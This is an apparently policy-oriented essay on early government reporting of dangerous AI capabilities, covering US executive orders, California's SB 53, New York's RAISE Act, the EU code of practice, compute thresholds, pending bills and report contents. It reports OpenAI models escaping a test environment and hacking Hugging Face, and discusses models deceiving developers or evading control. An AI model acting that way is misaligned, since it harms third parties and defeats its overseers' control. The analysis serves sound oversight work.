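# Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities Early: Standards, Agencies and Expertise Needed Before a Crisis

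## Why governments would want to know about a dangerous capability before it is used

Companies that build general-purpose AI models test them before release, including for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a company finds such an ability, it usually knows before anyone else. Capability reporting means telling a government about the ability before anyone has used it to hurt people, so that the agencies responsible for power grids, hospitals or weapons control have time to prepare. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached.

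The US government first required such reports by executive order in 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. It issued a new order in June 2026 that expands voluntary oversight but does not introduce licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### What counts as a dual-use capability

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that serves both protection and serious harm. Finding exploitable flaws in software is the standard example: a defender who finds a flaw closes it, and an attacker who finds the same flaw goes in through it. (Export-control lawyers use "dual-use" more narrowly, for goods with both commercial and military uses, which causes some confusion.)

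American discussion mostly starts from the text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register. Strictly, President Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" and not a capability, but the core of the definition is a description of what such a model can do. It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by:

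- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks, through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws across a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition also covers models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, and models whose developers have added safeguards to stop users from reaching it. These two parts are quoted less often than the list but matter as much. Both make sense if the worry is what a model could do in the wrong hands, since a thief or a clever user may remove the safeguards.

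Researchers kept building on the order's wording after the order itself had ended. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) started from it in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the most detailed proposal for a reporting system. They began with desk research, drafted recommendations, and tested them on 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, revising the design as they received criticism. Seven of the experts took part in a pilot workshop, and most of the rest were interviewed individually. Such interviews are a good way to learn where the people who would have to run a system expect it to fail, but a much weaker way to measure how many people agree with it. The interviewees did not necessarily endorse the final proposal.

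Many of these experts independently complained that the existing definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues call this one of the firmer points of consensus they met, though they give no tally. For example, it is unclear how much help to a would-be weapon-maker counts as "substantially" lowering the barrier. A company that cannot tell whether a capability qualifies may report everything for fear of liability and overwhelm the office that reads the reports. The US tip line for online child sexual abuse material has had similar trouble. Or the company may report too little, for fear that legal protections will not cover a report about something outside the definition. The problem is worst for capabilities without an established test, and the usual example is model autonomy (a model's ability to plan over long periods or copy itself to new machines).

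O'Brien and colleagues wanted a better definition to specify what level of performance amounts to "serious risk" and to add persuasion and manipulation to the list. They also wanted it to account for defensive uses, and possibly for a model's inclination to cause extreme harm as well as its ability to do so.

### Capability, incident and vulnerability reports

A capability report is a notice that a model can do something dangerous, sent before any harm has occurred. For example, a developer might tell the government that a model still in training can break into the control software of power stations unaided. If criminals later use the released model to get into a hospital's records, the developer's notice to a regulator is an incident report, because something harmful or nearly harmful has already happened.

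A vulnerability report describes a particular flaw in a product and goes to whoever can fix it. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists many such flaws, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely without logging in.

The categories can overlap. A user who talks a model out of its safeguards and reaches a dangerous ability has found both a vulnerability and a capability. A single capability, such as finding software flaws, can also produce thousands of vulnerability reports. But the categories call for different processes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a 2026 brief from the industry body of the largest developers, describes incident reporting as reactive and one-way, with the company notifying an authority after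 a defined event. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, and the Forum includes "capabilities of concern" in it, alongside vulnerabilities and threats.

That placement matters because sharing under the Forum's scheme is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 covering all three categories, and the Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that they have exchanged information under it. The Forum is still planning channels to governments, so a finding may reach a competitor but not the agency that guards the water supply. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) see value in incident reports too, but their policy memo to Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, argues for a separate capability channel because only capability reports can arrive before the worst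 incidents.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues propose a scheme with three roles. A finder is the developer, contracted tester, government tester or independent researcher who first identifies a dual-use capability. A coordinator is the office that receives the reports, ranks them and passes them on. A defender is an agency, company or other body that can reduce the harm a capability could do, or use it for protection. One organisation can hold more than one role, and developers are typically both finders and defenders.

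The arrangement is loosely adapted from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-established practice in cybersecurity. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the public hears about it afterwards. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) explains that people other than a program's maker can find its flaws, and that news of a flaw helps attackers if users have no remedy. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* follows a flaw from discovery through reporting, checking and ranking to a remedy, a public notice and installation by users. The aim is to give defenders room to act without adding to the attackers' advantage.

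Without a deadline, a maker may delay acting on a report. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 90 days. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the limit drops to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Governments also back coordinated disclosure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, as a guide for software suppliers who want to set up a programme.

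The analogy with software flaws holds for the order of disclosure (first tell those who can act, then the public) but is weaker in other respects. A software flaw sits in one product, and its maker can fix it. The developer of a model with a dangerous capability can restrict access to that model, but other developers will train models with the same ability. Many of the defenders who have to respond, such as hospitals, water companies and firms that synthesise DNA to order, had no part in building any of them. There is also no agreed publication date that can be extended, because the period of safety ends when the next developer catches up.

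### What lead time is worth

The case for early reporting rests on lead time, the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when a hostile actor can use it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a response can succeed only if hostile actors either do not know the capability exists or cannot get access to a model that has it. For models that might escape human control, they say a response also requires security strong enough to contain the model.

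Knowledge of a dangerous capability and access to it both eventually spread. Knowledge spreads through leaks, espionage or someone's post about a model already on sale. Access spreads when a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable computers can run), when a developer publishes the weights too soon, or when an employee abuses internal access. Reporting also slightly raises the risk of a leak, since each official who reads a report could leak it. This is why O'Brien and colleagues strongly emphasize a secure and carefully ordered flow of information.

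Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough upper limit on how long the second condition holds, because once one of them matches the best closed model, restricting access to the closed one achieves little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. *Open-weight models*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber abilities.

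Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (since renamed CAISSI), found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models, while Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The estimates differ because the tests do, but all of the 2026 estimates are under a year. They compare released models, so if a developer reports a capability during training, governments also gain the time between the report and the model's release.

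A hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues in 2024 seems to allow agencies more time than these figures suggest they would have. In it, a developer discovers mid-training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws for patching. A year later, an adversary builds an equally capable model and attacks, but achieves almost nothing. Under the 2026 estimates, the agencies might have had little more than half that year, plus the time before release.

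Lead time also has to be time in which defenders can do something. O'Brien and colleagues answer this with a long catalogue of possible responses, of which these are the main ones:

| Who | What they could do with the time |
|---|---|
| Governments | Study how exposed infrastructure is; order tests of comparable models to see whether the capability is widespread; use the model to strengthen defences; ask or compel DNA-synthesis firms to screen orders better; require the developer to guard against theft; gather intelligence on foreign efforts, warn allies and tighten export controls |
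| Developers | Limit who may use the model, how often and for what; withdraw it; pause training or release until countermeasures exist; secure the weights; lend experts and the model itself to defenders |
| Computing providers | Protect stored weights; keep records and watch for breaches of reporting rules; refuse to host a model; shut down a system that spreads like a computer worm |

The developer can act quickly but only on its own model, while governments can act on every developer's models, though several of their options need new legal powers or months of negotiation. A government that learns of a capability early may also be tempted to use it to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States send credible signals that it will not do this, and point to the yearly declarations that states make under the Biological Weapons Convention.

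Defenders have options, but they may not be able to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one in eight. Some reports were only days old, and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check and may include false alarms, so this ratio understates the maintainers' speed. Still, flaws were plainly being reported faster than they were fixed. Checking is also slow. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models had produced. A published fix can also help attackers until users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A few months' notice would help an organisation with engineers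 ready to use it far more than a volunteer project with a backlog.

### The fire alarm, and whether it came too early

The argument was harder to make in mid-2024 because no model seemed to have the capabilities in question. Kraprayoon and colleagues acknowledged that tests of the best models of the day gave no immediate concern that those models could meaningfully help attackers or cause severe accidents. They still proposed a small reporting system, and compared its function to a fire alarm. An office of about 15 people would take in reports, most of them from five to ten companies, and named agencies would lead groups of defenders. In the meantime, these people would settle what a report should look like, get to know one another and learn the subject. If firmer evidence of danger arrived, Congress and the president could add money and staff and move towards continuous monitoring.

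In 2024 it was reasonable to object that this was too early, since it would burden companies over a danger that no test had found. Kraprayoon and colleagues replied that the duty would fall on a handful of firms with the means to comply, and would not restrict what they built. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) offered a more general defence in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. Governments plan for terrorism and pandemics without knowing what form the next one will take or when it will come, and experts may not agree about an AI threat until it is dangerously close. Taken alone, that argument would justify unlimited preparation for anything plausible. It is a much stronger argument for a cheap system that can grow than for an expensive one.

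For cyber capabilities, the objection was outdated within two years. By March 2026 Anthropic had used Claude to find and validate more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, and by June the White House had returned to the question of early oversight. An office that opened in 2024 would have had well over a year of practice by then. This does not settle the timing for biological weapons or loss of control. A stronger version of the objection is that standards written before a capability exists may describe the wrong thing, and the experts' complaint about vague definitions suggests that standards written in 2024 might well have done so. However, the small office's work would have included developing better definitions.

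Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed had a different worry, that a system that responds to emergencies or sudden jumps can miss a danger that builds up in small steps (the "frog-in-boiling-water" problem). Their paper gives the example of an imaginary tool for designing viruses. A larger share of its designs works with each version, but no single version is a dramatic break from the last. Cyber ability in 2026 grew somewhat like this too. Those 500 flaws came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that drew most of the attention, so an alarm set to catch only the later jump would have sounded after the trend was already visible.

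Kraprayoon and colleagues accept that their small system would be better at catching sudden jumps in capability than slow growth, and they leave finer monitoring for later, once the evidence justifies it. But the evidence that would justify it is evidence of slow growth, which the small system is worst at collecting. Developers could partly fix this by sending in test results on a schedule, whether or not they had found anything alarming. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the leading companies run such tests roughly every quarter, so the results should exist. Scheduled reports would give a small staff more to read and put more sensitive material in government hands. O'Brien and colleagues take the experts' warning as a reason to have standing groups of defenders instead of relying on the president and the National Security Council, because most small gains will never merit a meeting at that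 level but still have to be tracked.

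## Which developers must report, and what triggers the duty

No U.S. federal law requires developers to tell the government when a model has a dangerous capability, though an early form of that duty existed until January 2025. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have written their own rules, members of Congress have drafted several bills, and the White House has collected promises from the companies. Each of these has to specify which companies must report and what event triggers a report, and most call for something other than a capability report.

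### The federal duty under Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of President Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team testing, in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

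The order defined these models by their dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure before a model exists, so it added a temporary numerical test. A model met the test if training took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and gather information about what industry can produce. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report. Each would report every quarter on any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would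 then send questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Quarterly reporting works better for training plans than for discoveries. A company that found a dangerous capability in the first week of a quarter could have waited almost three months to report it, which could use up much of the lead over open-weight models. The non-profit Future of Life Institute pointed out in its response to the bureau, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), that important developments could happen within days, between reports. It asked for a separate notice within one week whenever a company discovered a dual-use capability that it could not reasonably have expected from its planned work.

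Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act authorized this requirement. The government had used the act's information-gathering power to survey particular industries, but the proposed rule would have imposed a standing duty on companies that might sell nothing to the military. Some also objected that the government was compelling speech. The Supreme Court had weakened the department's position in June 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. No court ruled on the reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized its rule.

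### What California, New York and the European Union require

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies when they sell in Europe. Much of the detail is in a July 2025 code of practice, which companies may sign as one way to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show this by other means.

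| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25; the European Commission can add others |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
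| Capability or risk reports | Public report at release; summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Public safety framework and release report, close to California's | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; full model report by release |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
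| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which companies must put into practice and publish. A framework explains how a company will test for danger and respond to any it finds. An official can use it to check whether a company has a plan, but not to learn what the model now in training can do.

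The closest thing to a capability report in American law is a California rule that requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summary can cover a model months before its public release. However, a developer doesn't have to send the full assessment, can replace the default schedule with another "reasonable schedule", and has no separate deadline for reporting an alarming result. California's public report on a model isn't due until release, when the developer's exclusive access is ending.

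Europe's two-week notice comes earlier. A company can often send it before training ends because it can calculate in advance how much computing a run will need. But the notice concerns the size of the training run. It has until the model goes on sale to submit the report describing what the model can do and why the company considers the risk acceptable. So a company could discover a serious cyber capability in March, not tell the AI Office until it releases the model in July, and still meet both deadlines.

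The deadlines for reporting incidents are much tighter. Under the European code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Deadlines are easier to set for incidents than for test results, because an incident has a date and, usually, a victim. A capability may appear gradually over weeks of testing, and reasonable testers can disagree about which day they found it.

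### How California's law has worked

SB 53 has been in effect for almost a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law chiefly as a means of gathering evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons for them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. The study calls the law a critical first step, but says California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials still have important choices to make, including which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to rank incident reports. Contributors to the study have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so they know the system from several sides but are not complete outsiders.

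The hardest test came in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Yet SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's wording helps to explain this. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

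- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

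A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this gap a mistake. He also wrote SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed before signing this one. The narrower bill lost provisions before it passed, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. OpenAI opposed the law at the time but asked California to strengthen it a month after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

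A duty to report capabilities would have applied here whether or not anyone was hurt, because a model that can break out of its test environment and into another company's systems has a dual-use capability. If earlier tests had shown part of that ability, the developer would have had to report it then. California could widen its definition of an incident to include break-ins, but developers would still report them only after they happened.

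The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that departs from its own framework, so such an omission could break the law, though the complaint alone does not establish a violation.

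In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) links the lawsuit to the July hack. A lawsuit filed four months after a break-in may change how a company behaves later, but it comes too late to warn people defending other networks.

### Testing the computing-power threshold

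California, New York and the revoked federal order all drew their line at 10^26 operations. Computing power is attractive as a trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and because counting operations requires no judgement about danger. A common approximation for the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

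The result depends on figures that companies keep secret, so a regulator relying on outside estimates could not have told whether Anthropic's Opus 4 models exceeded the threshold. Vladimir_Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, used to assume that the models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. That gives 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^26, three times the threshold. Nesov's revised guess, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25, below the threshold.

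Nesov revised the guess because of a disclosure from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This matters in California because SB 53 counts later training towards the total.

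So a threshold written in 2023 to identify the most dangerous future models would have missed most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released three years later. Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most powerful models, crossed it and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. If so, the threshold would have caught the model that drew most of the attention in 2026 but missed Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already used to find hundreds of serious software flaws. Some of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed feared that an alarm system would miss this kind of gradual growth in capabilities.

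A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it has trained one model above the threshold, even if its other models fall below it. With enough revenue, it also needs a framework. But the release reports, the summaries of internal risk and the duties to report incidents apply only to "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. Anthropic can choose to publish the same documents for every model, but the statute does not require it to.

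Europe's threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered these models, since Nesov's lower estimate is still about seven times that. Lowering the American threshold to match would be a simple fix, but a temporary one, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Nesov estimates that the improvements of 2026 cut the requirement about threefold, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need 10^26. Two more improvements of that size would bring it close to the European threshold. A lower threshold would also cover more models that pose no unusual danger. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

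backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. If the very strongest models still require enormous runs, a threshold can still find those. The objection is strong against computing power as the only trigger and weaker against using it at all. A very large training run is a good reason for officials to contact a company early. A smaller one is poor evidence that the model is safe.

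Officials also need a way to check what a company tells them about its training. Chaudhry proposed a registry of large clusters of AI chips. Chip-makers and data centres would submit reports that the bureau could compare with the developers' own. The registry would be less useful if developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to appear in it.

### Ability, company size and unexpected findings

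A trigger based on measured ability is closer to what governments care about. The 2023 order's definition worked this way, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 returned to the idea, with a classified threshold for cyber abilities and a voluntary review for models that cross it. But ability is hard to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write for the testing organisation METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. An ability trigger also works only after someone has tested the model well, so a developer that tests half-heartedly can truthfully report that it found nothing.

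Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss, a measure that every developer already records. It captures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training and before reinforcement learning. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Developers often convert it to perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

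Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A model's loss could also trigger a report. Kaplan agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection is serious for cyber reporting, because models learn much of their coding skill in a training stage that loss doesn't measure.

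Company size is the easiest trigger to administer. California, New York and an early federal draft all set the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue, which exempts universities and small firms and leaves regulators with a short list of companies that can afford lawyers. But because revenue measures past sales, a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything could train a dangerous model and stay off the list.

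Of these triggers, only the Future of Life Institute's matches the idea of a capability report, because its one-week notice would have started from the discovery of the ability. But it covers only abilities that the company's plans gave it no good reason to expect, and the government needs to know about expected dangerous abilities too. A company that set out to build an expert hacking model, and succeeded, could wait for the next quarterly report.

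These triggers can be combined. A law could use computing power or revenue to decide which companies have duties, then require those companies to report a dangerous finding in any of their models, however small, within a fixed number of days. That would have covered Anthropic's smaller models in 2026. It would still miss a newcomer below both thresholds. The European approach is better for that case because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

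### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements to statutes. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. In early December, the administration's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines with the signatories, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

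By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dated commitments concern how a company organises itself, and a company could keep all of them without telling any official what its newest model can do. An auditor might well find a dangerous capability, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The pledges are voluntary, and Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord, although both take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

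### The bills in Congress

The current bills are based partly on the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to a news report on ArcaMax. It would also have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful as written because it would have displaced so much state law.

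Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that the LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* described as surprising. The July bill scaled developers' duties to their size and included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

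Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other bills have been introduced. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

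| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No licence, but the government can block a model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block it |
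| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing | Limits on the pace of development; liability for harm to third parties |

The bills would change who is likely to discover a dangerous capability first. Under SAFE AI, government staff would test a model before the company used it even internally, so they could discover the capability themselves, months before release. Under MONITOR, the information would emerge when a developer applied for approval, which is later but hard to avoid. FRONTIER would leave the government more dependent on what outside testers and the companies pass on. Under all three, a rule on prompt reporting would still be useful for capabilities that appear between tests. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting, civil penalties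 and emergency powers among SAFE AI's features, but does not mention a separate duty to report capabilities.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The government could block a model only if the foreseeable harm was more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The 72-hour deadline is good in itself, but it would run from the end of the assessment, so a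 danger found in the first week of a long assessment could go unreported until the assessment was over. "Imminent" is also a demanding standard for a capability that nobody has yet misused.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. Open models currently catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks in four to seven months, so they could catch up two to four times before the main duties began.

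### Should reporting be voluntary or compulsory?

The first argument for voluntary reporting is that so little is known. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies and an agency can revise an agreement within a week when a test becomes obsolete, while amending a statute may take years. People also speak more freely when a mistaken or incomplete report cannot lead to a fine. In a compulsory filing, a cautious lawyer would remove much of what makes a warning useful, such as a tester's suspicion about an odd result.

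Mandatory reporting can even discourage companies from testing for dangerous capabilities, since each dangerous finding could bring questions from officials and a delay. Voluntary reporting avoids this problem, but a law can also address it by requiring tests as well as reports. The European code and all three of the current bills do this in some form.

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that promises cover only the companies that make them. Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation is necessary to require independent monitors inside every AI developer. A company that voluntarily reports a capability and waits for defenders to prepare may also lose customers to a rival that found the same capability and did not report it. A duty that applies to every developer removes part of that advantage, which may be one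 reason large developers now ask for regulation. They may also expect rules to burden smaller competitors more.

The evidence from 2026 favours legally requiring developers to submit a short, basic notice. Companies have voluntarily shared information with each other, but the accord's published deadlines include no promise to tell the government about capabilities. The dispute over OpenAI's risk assessments also suggests that even published commitments need someone to enforce them. Detailed technical discussion is harder to compel and would probably suffer if every remark could lead to a penalty. A law could require a brief notice within days of a finding and leave much of the later exchange to voluntary agreement.

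A reporting duty also needs a penalty large enough to influence developers. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The European limit for the same company would be €15 million, because the fixed sum and the 3% share are about equal at that size, and the limit rises with revenue. If delaying a release costs a developer more than $1 million, the Californian fine alone gives it little financial reason to report a finding that might cause the delay.

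## What a capability report should contain

A developer can meet every deadline and still send a report that no agency can use. California and the European Union specify what their required documents must contain, but the most detailed ones are not due until release. O'Brien and colleagues list the fields an earlier notice could include in an appendix that draws on two older proposals. They present the list as a first attempt and say that its format and level of detail still need testing in practice.

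### The fields and the decisions they serve

The list starts with the developer's name and address (or the tester's, if an outside organisation made the finding) and an identifier for the model. With these, the coordinator knows whom to contact and can check whether two reports concern the same model. A product name is not enough to identify a model, because a developer saves many versions during training and may sell several under one name, and a dangerous ability may appear in only some of them. O'Brien and colleagues would ideally like every developer to use a standard identifier.

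The report should next mark how sensitive its information is, which determines who may read it. A single marking for the whole report would be too crude, because readers need different details. A hospital needs to know that attacks on its type of software may soon become easier, but not which programs have unrepaired flaws. O'Brien and colleagues would share some details only with the coordinator or the lead agency (the government body responsible for that kind of threat). These include the testers' names and the specifics of the developer's emergency plans, which help the coordinator rank the report.

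The longest field lists every dangerous-capability test that the developer ran during training and before release, with the results, the scale of the effort and the parties involved. Officials use it to decide whether the finding is real and whether to repeat the test themselves. The list should be complete because a developer that ran ten tests could otherwise report only the three with the mildest results. The tests that a model failed are also useful, because they suggest which defences can wait.

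The report should then describe the developer's current and planned safeguards and its plan for responding to an incident. This helps officials judge how long they can wait and whether the developer needs help, for example in guarding the model's weights. The report should also say which users each safeguard covers, because a plain list can mislead officials. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its filters against bioweapons requests were off. A report that listed those filters without saying where they applied would have been wrong about part of the company's own use, though accurate about the public product.

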